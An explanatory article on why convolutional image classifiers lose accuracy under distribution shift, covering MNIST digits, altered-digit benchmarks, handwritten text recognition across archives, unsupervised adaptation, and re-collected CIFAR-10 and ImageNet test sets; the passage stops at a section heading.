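# Convolutional neural networks under distribution shift: why accuracy falls and how far new training examples restore it

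## What it means for a classifier's inputs to change

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image-recognition program that applies the same small learned filters at every position of a picture. CNNs make very few mistakes on images that resemble their training examples, but their accuracy often falls on images that differ from them, such as forms filled in abroad or street photographs taken in fog, even when people can read the new images easily.

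The cause is called distribution shift, which is a difference between the distribution of the data a model was trained on and that of the data it is used on. A distribution here means all the possible pairs of image and label, together with how often each occurs. The source distribution is the one the model was first trained on, and the target distribution is the new one on which it must work. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new images from the training distribution, while out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on images from a different one. Estimates of how far accuracy falls between the two, and of how much of the loss new labelled examples can repair, depend a good deal on exactly what one measures.

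### One digit, from pixels to probabilities

A handwritten 7 can be scanned as a grid of 28 by 28 grey values. *Artifical Neural Networks* (Mehlig, 2019), a set of lecture notes from the University of Gothenburg, describes a CNN for such images that is small enough to follow step by step.

Its first layer holds 20 filters, each a 3 by 3 grid of weights. To apply a filter at one position, the program multiplies the nine pixel values there by the nine weights, adds the products and subtracts a threshold θ:

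b(i, j) = Σ w(p, q) · x(i + p − 1, j + q − 1) − θ, summed over p, q = 1, 2, 3.

A filter applies the same nine weights at every position. If the large weights lie in a horizontal row, the result is large wherever the image has a horizontal stroke. The grid of results from one filter is called a feature map, so 20 filters turn the 7 into 20 maps of 28 by 28 values (a border of zeros around the image keeps the size constant). LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, point out that when the digit moves sideways, its feature map moves by the same amount and is otherwise unchanged, because the weights are shared. Sharing also reduces the number of parameters. LeNet-5, their digit network, has 345,308 connections but only 60,000 adjustable parameters.

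The program then normalises each feature map by subtracting a mean, dividing by a standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset. During training it computes the mean and standard deviation from a small batch of images. In use it usually relies on averages stored from training, which may no longer fit once the images change. The program then sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, an operation called a rectified linear unit.

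Subsampling then shrinks each map. In Mehlig's network the program divides the map into 2 by 2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, which leaves 14 by 14 values. LeCun and colleagues, whose network averages the four values instead, give the reason for discarding detail: once a feature has turned up, its rough position relative to other features matters and its exact position does not. Their example happens to be a seven. An endpoint of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the endpoint of a roughly vertical stroke lower down are enough to identify it. (Subsampling has weaknesses of its own on shifted images.)

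A second layer of 30 filters, each spanning all 20 maps, and another round of subsampling produce 30 maps of 7 by 7. A third layer of 50 filters turns these into 50 maps of the same size, or 2,450 numbers. The last layer forms ten weighted sums of those numbers, one score for each digit. The softmax function converts the scores s into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)), summed over the ten digits j.

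Suppose the 7 gets a score of 6 for "7", 4 for "1" and 0 for the other eight digits. The softmax then gives 87% for "7", 12% for "1" and about 0.2% for each of the rest. The ten probabilities always add to one, so the classifier also labels a coffee stain as a digit, possibly with a high probability.

### Training, testing and what a test score covers

Counting filters, thresholds, scales and final weights, this network has about 44,000 adjustable numbers, and training sets them. For each labelled image the program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct digit. For the 7 above the loss is 0.14; had the writer meant a 1, it would be 2.1. Training minimises the average over the n images of the training set,

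L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; w),

where w stands for all the adjustable numbers, xᵢ for an image and yᵢ for its label. The program works out how L would respond to a small change in each number, moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this with batch after batch of images. Images that are absent from the sample have no influence on the result.

LeCun and colleagues write that the error rate in the field matters and that accuracy on the training set is of little practical interest. The standard estimate of the field error rate is the error on a test set of labelled images not used in training. They report that both theory and experiment show test error exceeding training error by roughly k(h/n)^α, where n is the number of training examples, h measures the network's capacity to fit arbitrary data, k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. More training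 examples therefore narrow the gap. The result assumes that both sets come from the same distribution.

The best-known test of this kind is MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test digits, each a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recount that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had released a training set written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a considerably harder test set written by 500 high-school students. To make the two sets match, the makers of MNIST put half of the students in each new set and filled up both with employees' digits. They also scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 box and centred it by its centre of mass. MNIST therefore measures in-distribution accuracy by design, since the test digits come from new writers but from the same two groups of people and through the same processing.

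On those terms, Mehlig's network does extremely well, classifying 98.99% of the digits correctly. Measured accuracy is somewhat uncertain even without a shift. Yadav and Bottou found this when they reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the dataset's makers had never distributed. A version of LeNet-5 had an error of 0.82% on the usual test digits and 1.08% on the recovered ones, with margins of 0.2 and 0.1 points respectively. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two sets of digits is therefore weak evidence of a shift.

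None of this automatically carries over to another distribution. In-distribution accuracy is an average that weights each image by how often the source produces it. Images that the source almost never produces add almost nothing to this average, yet the target may consist largely of them. Two networks can classify every MNIST digit identically and still differ on most digits from another scanner, which no MNIST score would show. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes the extreme case in which the inputs of a two-class task stay the same but the labels are swapped, so that a classifier that was right 99% of the time is now right 1% of the time. As Mehlig observes, holding back part of the training data as a check does not help either, since those images also come from the source. The two accuracies may well be linked in practice, but only tests on both distributions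 can establish this.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In this section, P is the source distribution, Q is the target distribution, x is an image and y is its label. The joint probability of x and y factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y). A common taxonomy, which *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) credits to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, sorts shifts by which of these factors change between P and Q.

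In covariate shift, the distribution of images changes (Q(x) ≠ P(x)), but the correct label for a given image does not (Q(y | x) = P(y | x)). For example, if writers switch from a felt-tip to a fine ballpoint, their strokes become thinner, but a 7 should still be labeled 7. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons of them.

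Covariate shift can lower accuracy even though the labelling rule stays the same, because the network has learned only an approximation to that rule. *Shift Happens* (2021) states that covariate shift can make a classifier underperform unless the classifier is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it picks the most probable label for every possible image. A trained CNN comes close to that only for images like those it was trained on. If the training set had hardly any thin strokes, they had little effect on the average loss, so training did little to correct the network's outputs for them. The change can be too small for a person to see. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error had left the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre, and that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set.

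In label shift, the proportions of the digits change but the way each digit looks does not, so Q(y) ≠ P(y) while Q(x | y) = P(x | y). For example, the ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, whereas a column of twentieth-century birth years is full of 1s and 9s. Clear digits remain as easy to classify as before, but the best answer for an unclear one may change, because by Bayes' rule the new probability of a label is proportional to the old probability times Q(y)/P(y). Suppose a well-fitted network gives a smudged figure 60% for "7" and 40% for "1" where the two digits are equally common. In documents where 1s are three times as common as 7s, the relative weights become 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for "1", so "1" becomes the better answer, with a probability of two thirds. Anyone who knows the new proportions can make this correction without retraining the network.

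Under concept shift, the same image needs a different label. *SHIFT15M* (2021), a paper on a fashion dataset, defines this as Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). In parts of continental Europe, people write 1 with a long upstroke and put a bar through the 7 to distinguish them. A figure with a slanting stroke at the top, a corner and a plain stem can therefore be a 1 there and a 7 in the United States. LeCun and colleagues identify a seven by exactly these features. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest type of shift because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels. Labelled examples from the new country can show which label is correct there. But if forms from both countries are mixed without a record of their origin, no classifier can label every such figure correctly from its shape alone.

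The types of shift are not always easy to separate. Some definitions limit "concept shift" to cases where P(x) or P(y) stays fixed, and the taxonomy of Moreno-Torres and colleagues includes a class called "other shift" for cases outside its named types. A batch of foreign forms will usually differ in pens, letterforms and the mix of digits all at once. If people can still read the new images easily and agree on the labels, covariate shift is probably the closest description.

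### Where the change comes from

A natural shift comes from a change in the world, such as different writers, a new camera or another season. Mehlig describes digits drawn on an iPad, which gave MNIST-trained networks great difficulty. A researcher makes a synthetic corruption by altering existing images, for example with blur or random noise on each pixel, while keeping their labels. The researcher can set the strength of the corruption and compare every altered image with its clean original, so the cause of any loss in accuracy is known. Natural shifts are closer to what users encounter, but it is hard to tell which difference between the images causes the errors. Mehlig suspected the slender strokes of the iPad digits but could not rule out other differences. Adversarial changes are tiny alterations computed to make a particular network misclassify, and they belong to the study of attacks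 and defences.

### Coping, gaining and keeping

The complaint that CNNs "adapt poorly" conflates three questions: whether the model stays accurate on the target data without further training, which can be checked by comparing its source and target accuracy; how much target accuracy it gains from new labelled examples; and whether it keeps its source accuracy after training on them. The answers can differ for the same network. For example, it might fail badly on digits from a new scanner, regain nearly all its lost accuracy after training on a few hundred of them, and become much worse at the digits it used to classify well.

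The size of a gain means little without knowing how much there was to gain. Ceiling accuracy supplies that: it is the accuracy on the target distribution of a comparable model that trained on plentiful labelled target data. The recovered share is then

recovered share = (accuracy after adding examples − accuracy before) / (ceiling accuracy − accuracy before),

with all three accuracies measured on the target.

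For example, a network might have 99% accuracy on its source and 80% on the target. If training on some target examples raises its target accuracy to 90%, and a comparable network trained on plentiful target data reaches 98%, then the recovered share is (90 − 80)/(98 − 80) = 10/18, or 56%, regardless of the source accuracy.

The recovered share should not be measured against source accuracy, because the new images may be harder. Blur removes detail, and hurried writers leave loops open, so some images no longer contain enough information for a reliable answer. The two halves of MNIST's test set suggest how large such differences can be. According to Yadav and Bottou, the employees' half is very clean and contributes little to the total error. If nearly all of LeNet-5's 0.82% error falls on the students' half, the error there is about 1.6%, even though the network trained on tens of thousands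 of digits from each group. In the invented example, a ceiling of 92% instead of 98% would raise the recovered share to 10/12, or 83%. Dividing by the distance to the source accuracy would give 10/19, or 53%, with either ceiling, and would penalize the network for errors that plentiful target data could not have prevented.

A different architecture or a larger target set gives a different ceiling, so recovered shares from two studies are only roughly comparable. The share can exceed 100% if training on source and target examples together gives higher accuracy than training on target examples alone. It also varies widely by chance when the network starts close to the ceiling. If the network starts at 97.5% and the ceiling is 98%, there are only 0.5 points to recover, while the margin of error on a test set of 10,000 images is about 0.3 points.

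## Handwriting: how much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar digits and documents

Most of the controlled tests on single digits date from 2019 and use networks that are tiny by current standards. The tests are still useful because a researcher can change one property of a digit and keep everything else the same.

The digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered serve as a control because they are new but come from the same source as the usual test set. LeNet-5's error on them was only about a quarter of a percentage point higher than on the usual test set. Two simpler methods were also slightly less accurate on the new digits, though the differences were mostly within the margin of error. One was k-nearest neighbours, which gives an image the most common label among the training images closest to it. The other was the support vector machine, which fits boundaries between the classes. The ranking of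 the classifiers stayed broadly the same. Much larger losses on other digits therefore need an explanation beyond the digits being new.

### Altered digits

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, altered the MNIST test digits in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog, rotation and lines drawn across the digit. They set the strength of each of 31 candidate alterations so that it lowered CNN accuracy but left the digit readable, then kept 15 that caused different kinds of failure. The table gives the accuracy in percent of three of their six models, none of them trained on these alterations.

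| Test digits | Plain CNN | CNN trained against adversarial changes | Capsule network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| Dotted line across the digit | 98.1 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Higher brightness | 97.3 | 44.6 | 19.7 |
| Motion blur | 93.7 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 65.2 | 16.3 |
| Central stripe turned negative | 91.5 | 62.5 | 30.3 |
| Outlines only (Canny edges) | 67.2 | 79.8 | 78.5 |
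| Digit moved off centre | 56.3 | 53.8 | 63.7 |
| Mean of all 15 alterations | 90.7 | 78.8 | 76.1 |

The plain CNN misclassifies an average of 9.3% of altered digits, about twelve times its 0.78% error on unaltered digits. Mu and Gilmer report a mean accuracy of 91.2% because they include the unaltered digits as a sixteenth test. Two of the 15 alterations cause more than half of the errors on altered digits. One moves the digit away from the centre, where MNIST always puts it, and the other replaces each stroke with its outline. On the other 13, the network's accuracy averages 95.1%.

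Mu and Gilmer chose the strengths of the alterations to expose weaknesses, so the twelvefold increase is weak evidence of how often such losses occur in practice. The network does fail on images that still contain enough information to identify the digit, since the same CNN reached at least 98.6% on every alteration after further training on it. Most of the misread digits are also easy for people to read, though this is based on the researchers' own inspection and not a trial with human readers.

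The ranking of models had held on new digits from the same source, but it changed on the altered digits. The capsule network, whose units form small vectors meant to represent parts of a shape, was the most accurate of the six on unaltered digits and the least accurate on average over the altered ones. Training against adversarial changes also lowered average accuracy on the altered digits. For an explanation, Mu and Gilmer point to earlier work on one such network. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a network can resist tiny changes by effectively rounding each pixel at mid-grey. A brighter background can push pixels past that threshold across the whole image. The plain CNN had the highest mean accuracy of the six on the altered digits, which counts against the idea that ordinary CNNs are especially brittle.

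*Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2019) compared a CNN with older kinds of classifier. Its program enlarges a digit fourfold, converts it to pure black and white, and finds the centre line of the strokes. It then either swells the stroke around one random point or cuts three gaps across it, each 1.5 pixels wide, and shrinks the image back to its original size. People can still identify the digits easily.

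The four classifiers trained on ordinary digits only. A third of the mixed test set was unaltered and the rest was swollen or fractured, so the loss on altered digits alone is

loss = (accuracy on unaltered digits − accuracy on the mixed set) × 3/2.

For the CNN, a version of LeNet-5, this gives (98.95 − 95.33) × 3/2 = 5.4 points. The same calculation gives the last two columns of the table.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered digits (%) | Loss on altered digits (points) | Accuracy on altered digits (%) | Error multiplied by |
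|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 96.3 | 1.5 | 94.7 | 1.4 |
| Support vector machine | 95.7 | 4.9 | 90.9 | 2.1 |
| Fully connected network | 98.0 | 7.2 | 90.7 | 4.6 |
| CNN | 99.0 | 5.4 | 93.5 | 6.2 |

Whether the CNN is unusually fragile depends on how the loss is measured. Its accuracy fell by about as many percentage points as the support vector machine's and by fewer than that of the fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit connects to every pixel. Its error grew by the greatest factor, largely because its original error was so small. Accuracy on the altered digits probably matters most in use, and the CNN's was the second highest.

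K-nearest neighbours came first, and Castro and colleagues suggest this is because a bulge or gap in a digit changes only a few pixels, so the distances between images barely change. The advantage would presumably disappear if the whole digit moved, since that changes nearly every pixel along the strokes. Castro and colleagues offer the figures as examples, and a one-point difference between two classifiers should not be given much weight.

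### Thin strokes and engraved characters

A new writer or a new pen often changes the thickness of the strokes. Mehlig's textbook describes a small test on digits drawn with thin strokes on an iPad. After the digits were scaled and centred in the same way as MNIST, a CNN trained on MNIST classified about 90% of them correctly. Mehlig then normalised the line thickness to 10, close to the MNIST value of about 9.7, and the network misread 2 of 60 digits, an accuracy of about 97%.

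The test used only 60 digits, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 89% to 99%, and Mehlig calls the comparison rough. If the 90% figure comes from the same 60 digits, the improvement is only four more digits classified correctly. Still, it seems plausible that thickness was a large part of the problem. The remedy is easy to apply because it needs neither labels nor retraining, although somebody has to work out which property has changed.

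A network's own uncertainty is a poor guide to whether a digit is unfamiliar. Castro and colleagues trained LeNet-5 only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels, then tested it on both thin and thick ones. To estimate its uncertainty, they ran it repeatedly with random units switched off and measured how much the outputs varied. The uncertainty was clearly higher above about 5 pixels but did not jump at 3, the limit of the training digits. When used to detect unfamiliar digits, it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rebuilding error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, did better, at 0.85.

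The largest loss on single characters comes from a much bigger change, from handwriting to engraved metal. In *Domain Adaptation Based Pipeline for Character Classification and Handwritten Text Recognition*, Imbert, Corbillé and colleagues (2026) trained a CNN on 217,076 handwritten digits and capital letters from EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST. They tested it on serial numbers engraved in dots on manufactured parts, which contained 32 classes of character. They measured performance by macro F1-score. For each class, this score combines the share of the network's predictions of that class that are right with the share of the class's characters that the network finds. It is then averaged over the classes, so rare characters count as much as common ones.

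The handwriting-trained network scored 9% on the engraved characters. The same architecture scored 85% after training on 9,314 labelled engraved characters. The handwritten data lacks two of the classes, the dot and the slash, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Imbert and colleagues also drew 190,000 synthetic characters with three dot-style fonts and artificial shadows. Adding these to the handwritten training data raised the score from 9% to 52%.

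### Lines of text

Reading a line of handwriting is harder than classifying a digit, because the program must also find where each character begins and ends. The usual measure is the character error rate (CER), which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or substitute to correct a transcription, divided by the length of the true text. If a program reads "seventeen" as "seuenten", the correction takes one substitution and one insertion, so the CER is 2/9, or 22%.

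A typical line reader begins with convolutional layers, which turn the image into a sequence of feature vectors from left to right. Further layers combine each vector with information from its neighbours. The reader then produces text using either connectionist temporal classification (CTC) or an autoregressive decoder. With CTC, the network computes a probability for each character and for a blank at every position, then the program merges repeated characters and drops the blanks. An autoregressive decoder writes one character at a time, each depending on those already written. It therefore learns more than a CTC network about which letters tend to follow one another, but this helps only if the language stays similar to that of the training data.

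Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza tested eight handwritten text recognition architectures, with between 1.7 and 90 million parameters, in *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models* (2025). They trained each architecture separately on seven datasets and tested every trained model on the six datasets it had not seen, for a total of 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 cross-dataset tests. They trained all models from scratch with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images (rotated, sheared, thickened, thinned or noisy) with the same labels. All models used a common set of 94 symbols instead of a separate alphabet for each dataset.

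The table shows the range of CER across the eight architectures. For each architecture, the last column uses the best source among the other six datasets.

| Target dataset | Language and period | CER when trained on it (%) | CER from the best other source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimes | French, 2011 | 3.7–12.0 | 21.3–35.5 |
| Bentham | English, 18th–19th century | 4.7–10.0 | 25.3–43.5 |
| IAM | English, 1999 | 5.8–15.0 | 28.6–49.1 |
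| George Washington | English, 1755 | 8.2–9.3 | 31.1–49.8 |
| Saint-Gall | Latin, 9th–12th century | 7.2–17.1 | 33.6–55.3 |
| Rodrigo | Spanish, 1545 | 1.7–3.9 | 38.5–65.3 |
| READ 2016 | German, 15th–19th century | 5.2–17.0 | 75.3–92.6 |

Averaged over the datasets, the architectures had a character error rate of 5.3 to 9.7% in-distribution and 37.4 to 53.9% when trained on the best other dataset. The mean gap was 37.6 percentage points. At the higher error rates, an archivist would probably do better to transcribe the page from scratch than to correct the output.

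Three choices in the calculation affect these averages but not the overall conclusion. Taking the best of six sources makes the cross-dataset figures look better than they would in practice, since nobody with an untranscribed archive knows in advance which source is best. The in-distribution figures leave out the seven of 56 training runs in which a model failed to learn even its own dataset, all of them involving the two smallest datasets. Including READ 2016 makes the results look worse, raising the average for the best architecture, a fully convolutional network called VAN, from 31.1% to 37.4%.

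No design choice came close to recovering the accuracy lost on unfamiliar documents. CTC models had a lower average character error rate than autoregressive ones (40.4% against 48.7%), and larger models did no better than small ones. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza also tried saving each model when it performed best on validation data from the target dataset. This made practically no difference, so stopping training at the wrong point does not explain the poor results.

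### How much of the loss is linguistic

A model that trains on English and then meets Latin faces unfamiliar letter sequences as well as unfamiliar handwriting. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza tried to separate the two. For visual divergence they trained an autoencoder A on the source images and measured how badly it rebuilds the m images x of the target:

visual divergence = (1/m) Σ ‖A(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖².

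For textual divergence they compared how often short character sequences occur in the two texts. Let P(g) be the frequency of a sequence g in the source text and Q(g) its frequency in the target text. For sequences of length n the divergence is

D(n) = Σ P(g) log (P(g)/Q(g)), summed over all sequences g of that length,

and the final figure is the average of D(1) to D(5). It is zero if the two texts use every sequence equally often.

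Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind the correlations among many measured ones. The factor that tracks textual divergence had a correlation of 0.62 with the out-of-distribution error, and the factor that tracks visual divergence had a correlation of −0.3. They conclude that textual divergence matters most and that visual divergence has a modest effect.

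The textual result is hard to interpret causally. Four of the five languages occur in only one dataset each, so a change of language nearly always brings a change of script, period and writer. The negative correlation for visual divergence means that greater divergence went with lower error, which does not fit their interpretation that visual differences somewhat increase error. This may be because the autoencoder's error depends on paper, contrast and the amount of ink at least as much as on the shapes of letters. They say that the visual factor needs more research.

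Their experiment with synthetic data gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of language. They used 4,000 fonts that imitate handwriting to render 100,000 lines of text in five languages from a Wikipedia-based collection. On the real datasets, models trained on these lines had a lower CER than models trained on real handwriting from elsewhere, by about 6 points on average when the synthetic text was in the wrong language and by over 11 when it was in the right one. Since the fonts did not change, matching the language accounts for roughly 5 points.

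That effect is real but explains only a small part of the gap of nearly 38 points. The true effect may be larger, because modern Wikipedia text is a poor match for sixteenth-century Spanish. Even so, the result suggests that something other than the choice of language causes most of the loss.

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza also tried to predict the error on a new collection without transcribing any of it. They combined the model's source error, its calibration (how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right), its size and the divergence measures. General text in the target's language can replace the unknown transcriptions when measuring textual divergence. The predictions were off by 10.9 points on average. In the abstract, 70% of the predictions are reported to be within 10 points, but in the body of the paper the share reaches about 70% only in the band from 10 to 15 points.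 Either way, such a prediction could warn that a model will be useless on a collection, but it could hardly distinguish a CER of 5% from one of 15%, the range where someone would need to decide whether to use the output.

### Adapting to pages without transcriptions

In *DRA-HTR*, Pathirage, Imbert and colleagues (2026) found similar losses with a different selection of documents. They used a line reader with convolutional and recurrent layers and seven datasets in English, German, Norwegian and Swedish. The reader's CER was 1.5 to 3.8% when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. Across the 42 pairs in which the training and test datasets differed, the CER averaged 54.4%, and only three pairs were below 30%. With only the best source for each target, as in the study of 336 tests, the average is 36.2%, close to VAN's 37.4%.

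Error rates were often high even when the training and test documents shared a language. Training on one Swedish collection and testing on another gave a character error rate (CER) of 48% in one direction and 50% in the other. For two books from the same Norwegian collection, the rates were 18% and 37%. The lowest CER, 13%, came from training on IAM and testing on Bentham, which are both in English, although about two centuries separate some of their pages.

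The method that Pathirage and colleagues propose uses untranscribed pages from the target collection, which archives usually have in quantity. It produces training images that look like the target and whose text is already known:

1. A line reader trains on the labelled source lines.
2. An encoder network turns a source line and a target line into feature maps. From the source line, a second network extracts the content, a map that keeps the spatial layout of the writing. From the target line it extracts the style, a short list of numbers from which the layout has been averaged out.
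3. A generator rebuilds the source line in the target's style. At each stage k it computes h = ReLU((1 + γ(s)) · F(c) + β(s)), where F(c) are the normalised feature maps that come from the content c, and γ(s) and β(s) are a scale and a shift that depend on the style s. ReLU is the rectified linear unit.
4. Another network learns to tell patches of generated lines from patches of real target lines, which pushes the generator towards realistic ink, paper and strokes.
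5. The line reader trains further on the generated lines, with the original source transcriptions as labels.

The generator may change the letters along with the style, so that the transcription no longer matches the image. To limit this, the line reader also transcribes the generated lines during the later part of the generator's training, and the generator is penalized for the errors. This check has to start late because early images are too poor to give a useful signal. In a test with READ 2016 as the source and Bentham as the target, adding the check lowered the character error rate (CER) from 16.9% to 13.5%.

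Across all 42 pairs, adaptation reduced the average character error rate by 39 points, from 54.4% to 15.4%. The paper's headline improvement of 13.52 points compares the new method with the older adaptation method of Imbert and colleagues, which reached 28.91% on the same pairs, against 15.39% for the new one. The new method's results also vary less between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 points instead of 7.2.

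Models trained with labelled data from the target itself averaged a character error rate (CER) of 3.0%. If accuracy is taken as 100% minus the CER, adaptation recovered (54.4 − 15.4)/(54.4 − 3.0), or 76%, of the lost accuracy without using any transcribed target lines in the adaptation step. However, Pathirage and colleagues chose the best version of each model on a validation set and do not make clear whether its lines came from the source or the target. If they came from the target, the result did depend partly on target labels. The adapted models' 15.4% error is also still about five times that of models trained with target labels.

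Changing only the look of the training lines also removed nearly all of the disadvantage of English sources. The generated lines keep the source text, so a reader that adapts from English to Norwegian never trains on Norwegian text. On one of the Norwegian books, adaptation lowered the CER from 37% to 5.1% with IAM as the source and from 33% to 5.4% with Bentham, compared with a fall from 18% to 4.3% with the other Norwegian book. The shifts in language and handwriting may interact. When the strokes are hard to interpret, a reader may depend more on familiar letter sequences, so a foreign language would do most harm when the handwriting is unfamiliar too.

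The older method had already worked well on a different benchmark, READ 2018, where Imbert and colleagues trained on 11,903 lines from 17 documents and tested on five others. Without adaptation, the CER ranged from 10 to 36% and averaged 23%. This is much lower than the 54% for single sources, perhaps partly because the training documents were more varied, although the datasets also differ. Adaptation with 16 untranscribed pages per document reduced the average to 6%. On four of the five documents, the adapted network had a lower CER than the same network after fine-tuning (further training) on 16 transcribed pages, but the difference clearly exceeded the variation between runs only for Schiller. The exception was Ricordi, the only Italian document, where the CER was 14% and varied widely between runs.

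The same approach raised the F1-score on the engraved serial numbers from 52% to 76%, closing about three quarters of the gap to the network trained on labelled engravings.

### General multimodal models

All the line readers above trained on one collection or a few. General multimodal models, which take both images and text as input, train on far larger and more varied material, so they might not have a comparable gap. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza tested three of them (InstructBLIP, LLaVA-NeXT and Kosmos-2) without handwriting-specific training and reported clear limitations. But these three date from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved so much since that this result is weak evidence about those in use in 2026.

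Pathirage and colleagues used newer models only to correct the line reader's output. They gave Qwen, a language model, the line reader's 20 best guesses for each line and the neighbouring lines, but not the image, and asked for a corrected transcription. This lowered the average character error rate (CER) from 15.4% to 13.2%. When the line reader was trained on READ 2016 and tested on Bentham, Qwen lowered the CER from 13.5% to 9.3%, while Gemini, given the same instructions, lowered it only to 13.0%. These results measure text correction and are not evidence of how well either model reads a page.

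Correction helped mostly on the English datasets. With READ 2016 as the source, it lowered the CER on IAM from 18.1% to 12.8%, but on one of the Swedish collections only from 16.5% to 15.6%. Qwen may be better at English. Its training data may also have included some of the test text, since the IAM and Bentham transcriptions have circulated for years.

The same doubt would apply to a multimodal model that read these pages directly. A low CER on IAM might mean that the model reads unfamiliar handwriting well, or that it had already seen this handwriting in training. A convincing test would need pages that were not online before the model's training ended, preferably from an archive with no published transcriptions.

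## Photographs: how the loss depends on the network and its training data

Tests on handwriting have mostly compared a few small networks, but researchers who work with photographs have compared hundreds of models on the same tests, and thousands in one study. Their results can therefore show which properties of a network are associated with a smaller loss of accuracy. Most of this work uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has tiny photographs in ten classes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, each photograph with roughly 100 times as many pixels as one in CIFAR-10.

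### Two test sets, collected again

By 2019, researchers had been tuning networks against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by repeating the original procedures, to see how well the same networks would classify them.

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues returned to Tiny Images, the larger collection from which the dataset was drawn, and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. Two of the researchers labelled the candidates under the original instructions, and the final set had 2,000 images. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then selected the pictures that showed a given class from grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each picture, and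 the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original test images, so the researchers could choose 10,000 new images with a similar spread of selection frequencies.

Every model lost accuracy on the new images. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Original test set (%) | New test set (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10* | | | |
| Best CNN (a PyramidNet) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
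| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| Random features (not a CNN) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| *ImageNet* | | | |
| Best CNN (PNASNet) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (not a CNN) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

Across all models, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 network lost the fewest points, though its error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

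Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two test errors into three parts:

old test error − new test error = (old test error − true error on the old distribution) + (true error on the old distribution − true error on the new one) + (true error on the new distribution − new test error).

The last part is sampling error, which is small, since the 95% margin on 10,000 images is at most one point. The first part is the effect of reusing the test set. If years of tuning had fitted the networks to the old test images, the newest networks should have had the least to show for it on new images. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the lines that best fit the results have slopes above 1:

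CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old images therefore came with more than one additional point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that test-set reuse could still have added the same fixed amount to every model's accuracy drop. To rule that out, they would have needed unused test images from the original draw, which they did not have for either dataset. The MNIST digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered come close to such a test, and error rose only slightly on them.

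That leaves the middle part, a difference between the images themselves. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates. On the set of images that workers selected most often (93% of the time on average), accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower on the set with an average selection frequency of 85%, and 11.8 points lower on the matched set, which averaged 73%. All three sets had been checked by hand for wrong labels. Accuracy evidently depends a great deal on how typical a picture is of its class, and a small change in the selection rule can shift accuracy by more than most advances in network design.

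The matched set may also have been a worse match than it looked. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that the accuracy drop on the new ImageNet set is below 3.6%. A likely reason for the discrepancy is noise in the selection frequencies, which are based on few votes. Many pictures from a raw Flickr search are poor examples of their class, so one that scores 70% is more likely to have scored that high by luck than an original test image with the same score, which had already passed ImageNet's own selection. If so, the networks' errors on the new pictures are real, but they come more from the pictures being harder than from a failure to generalise to pictures of equal difficulty.

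### A nearly straight line

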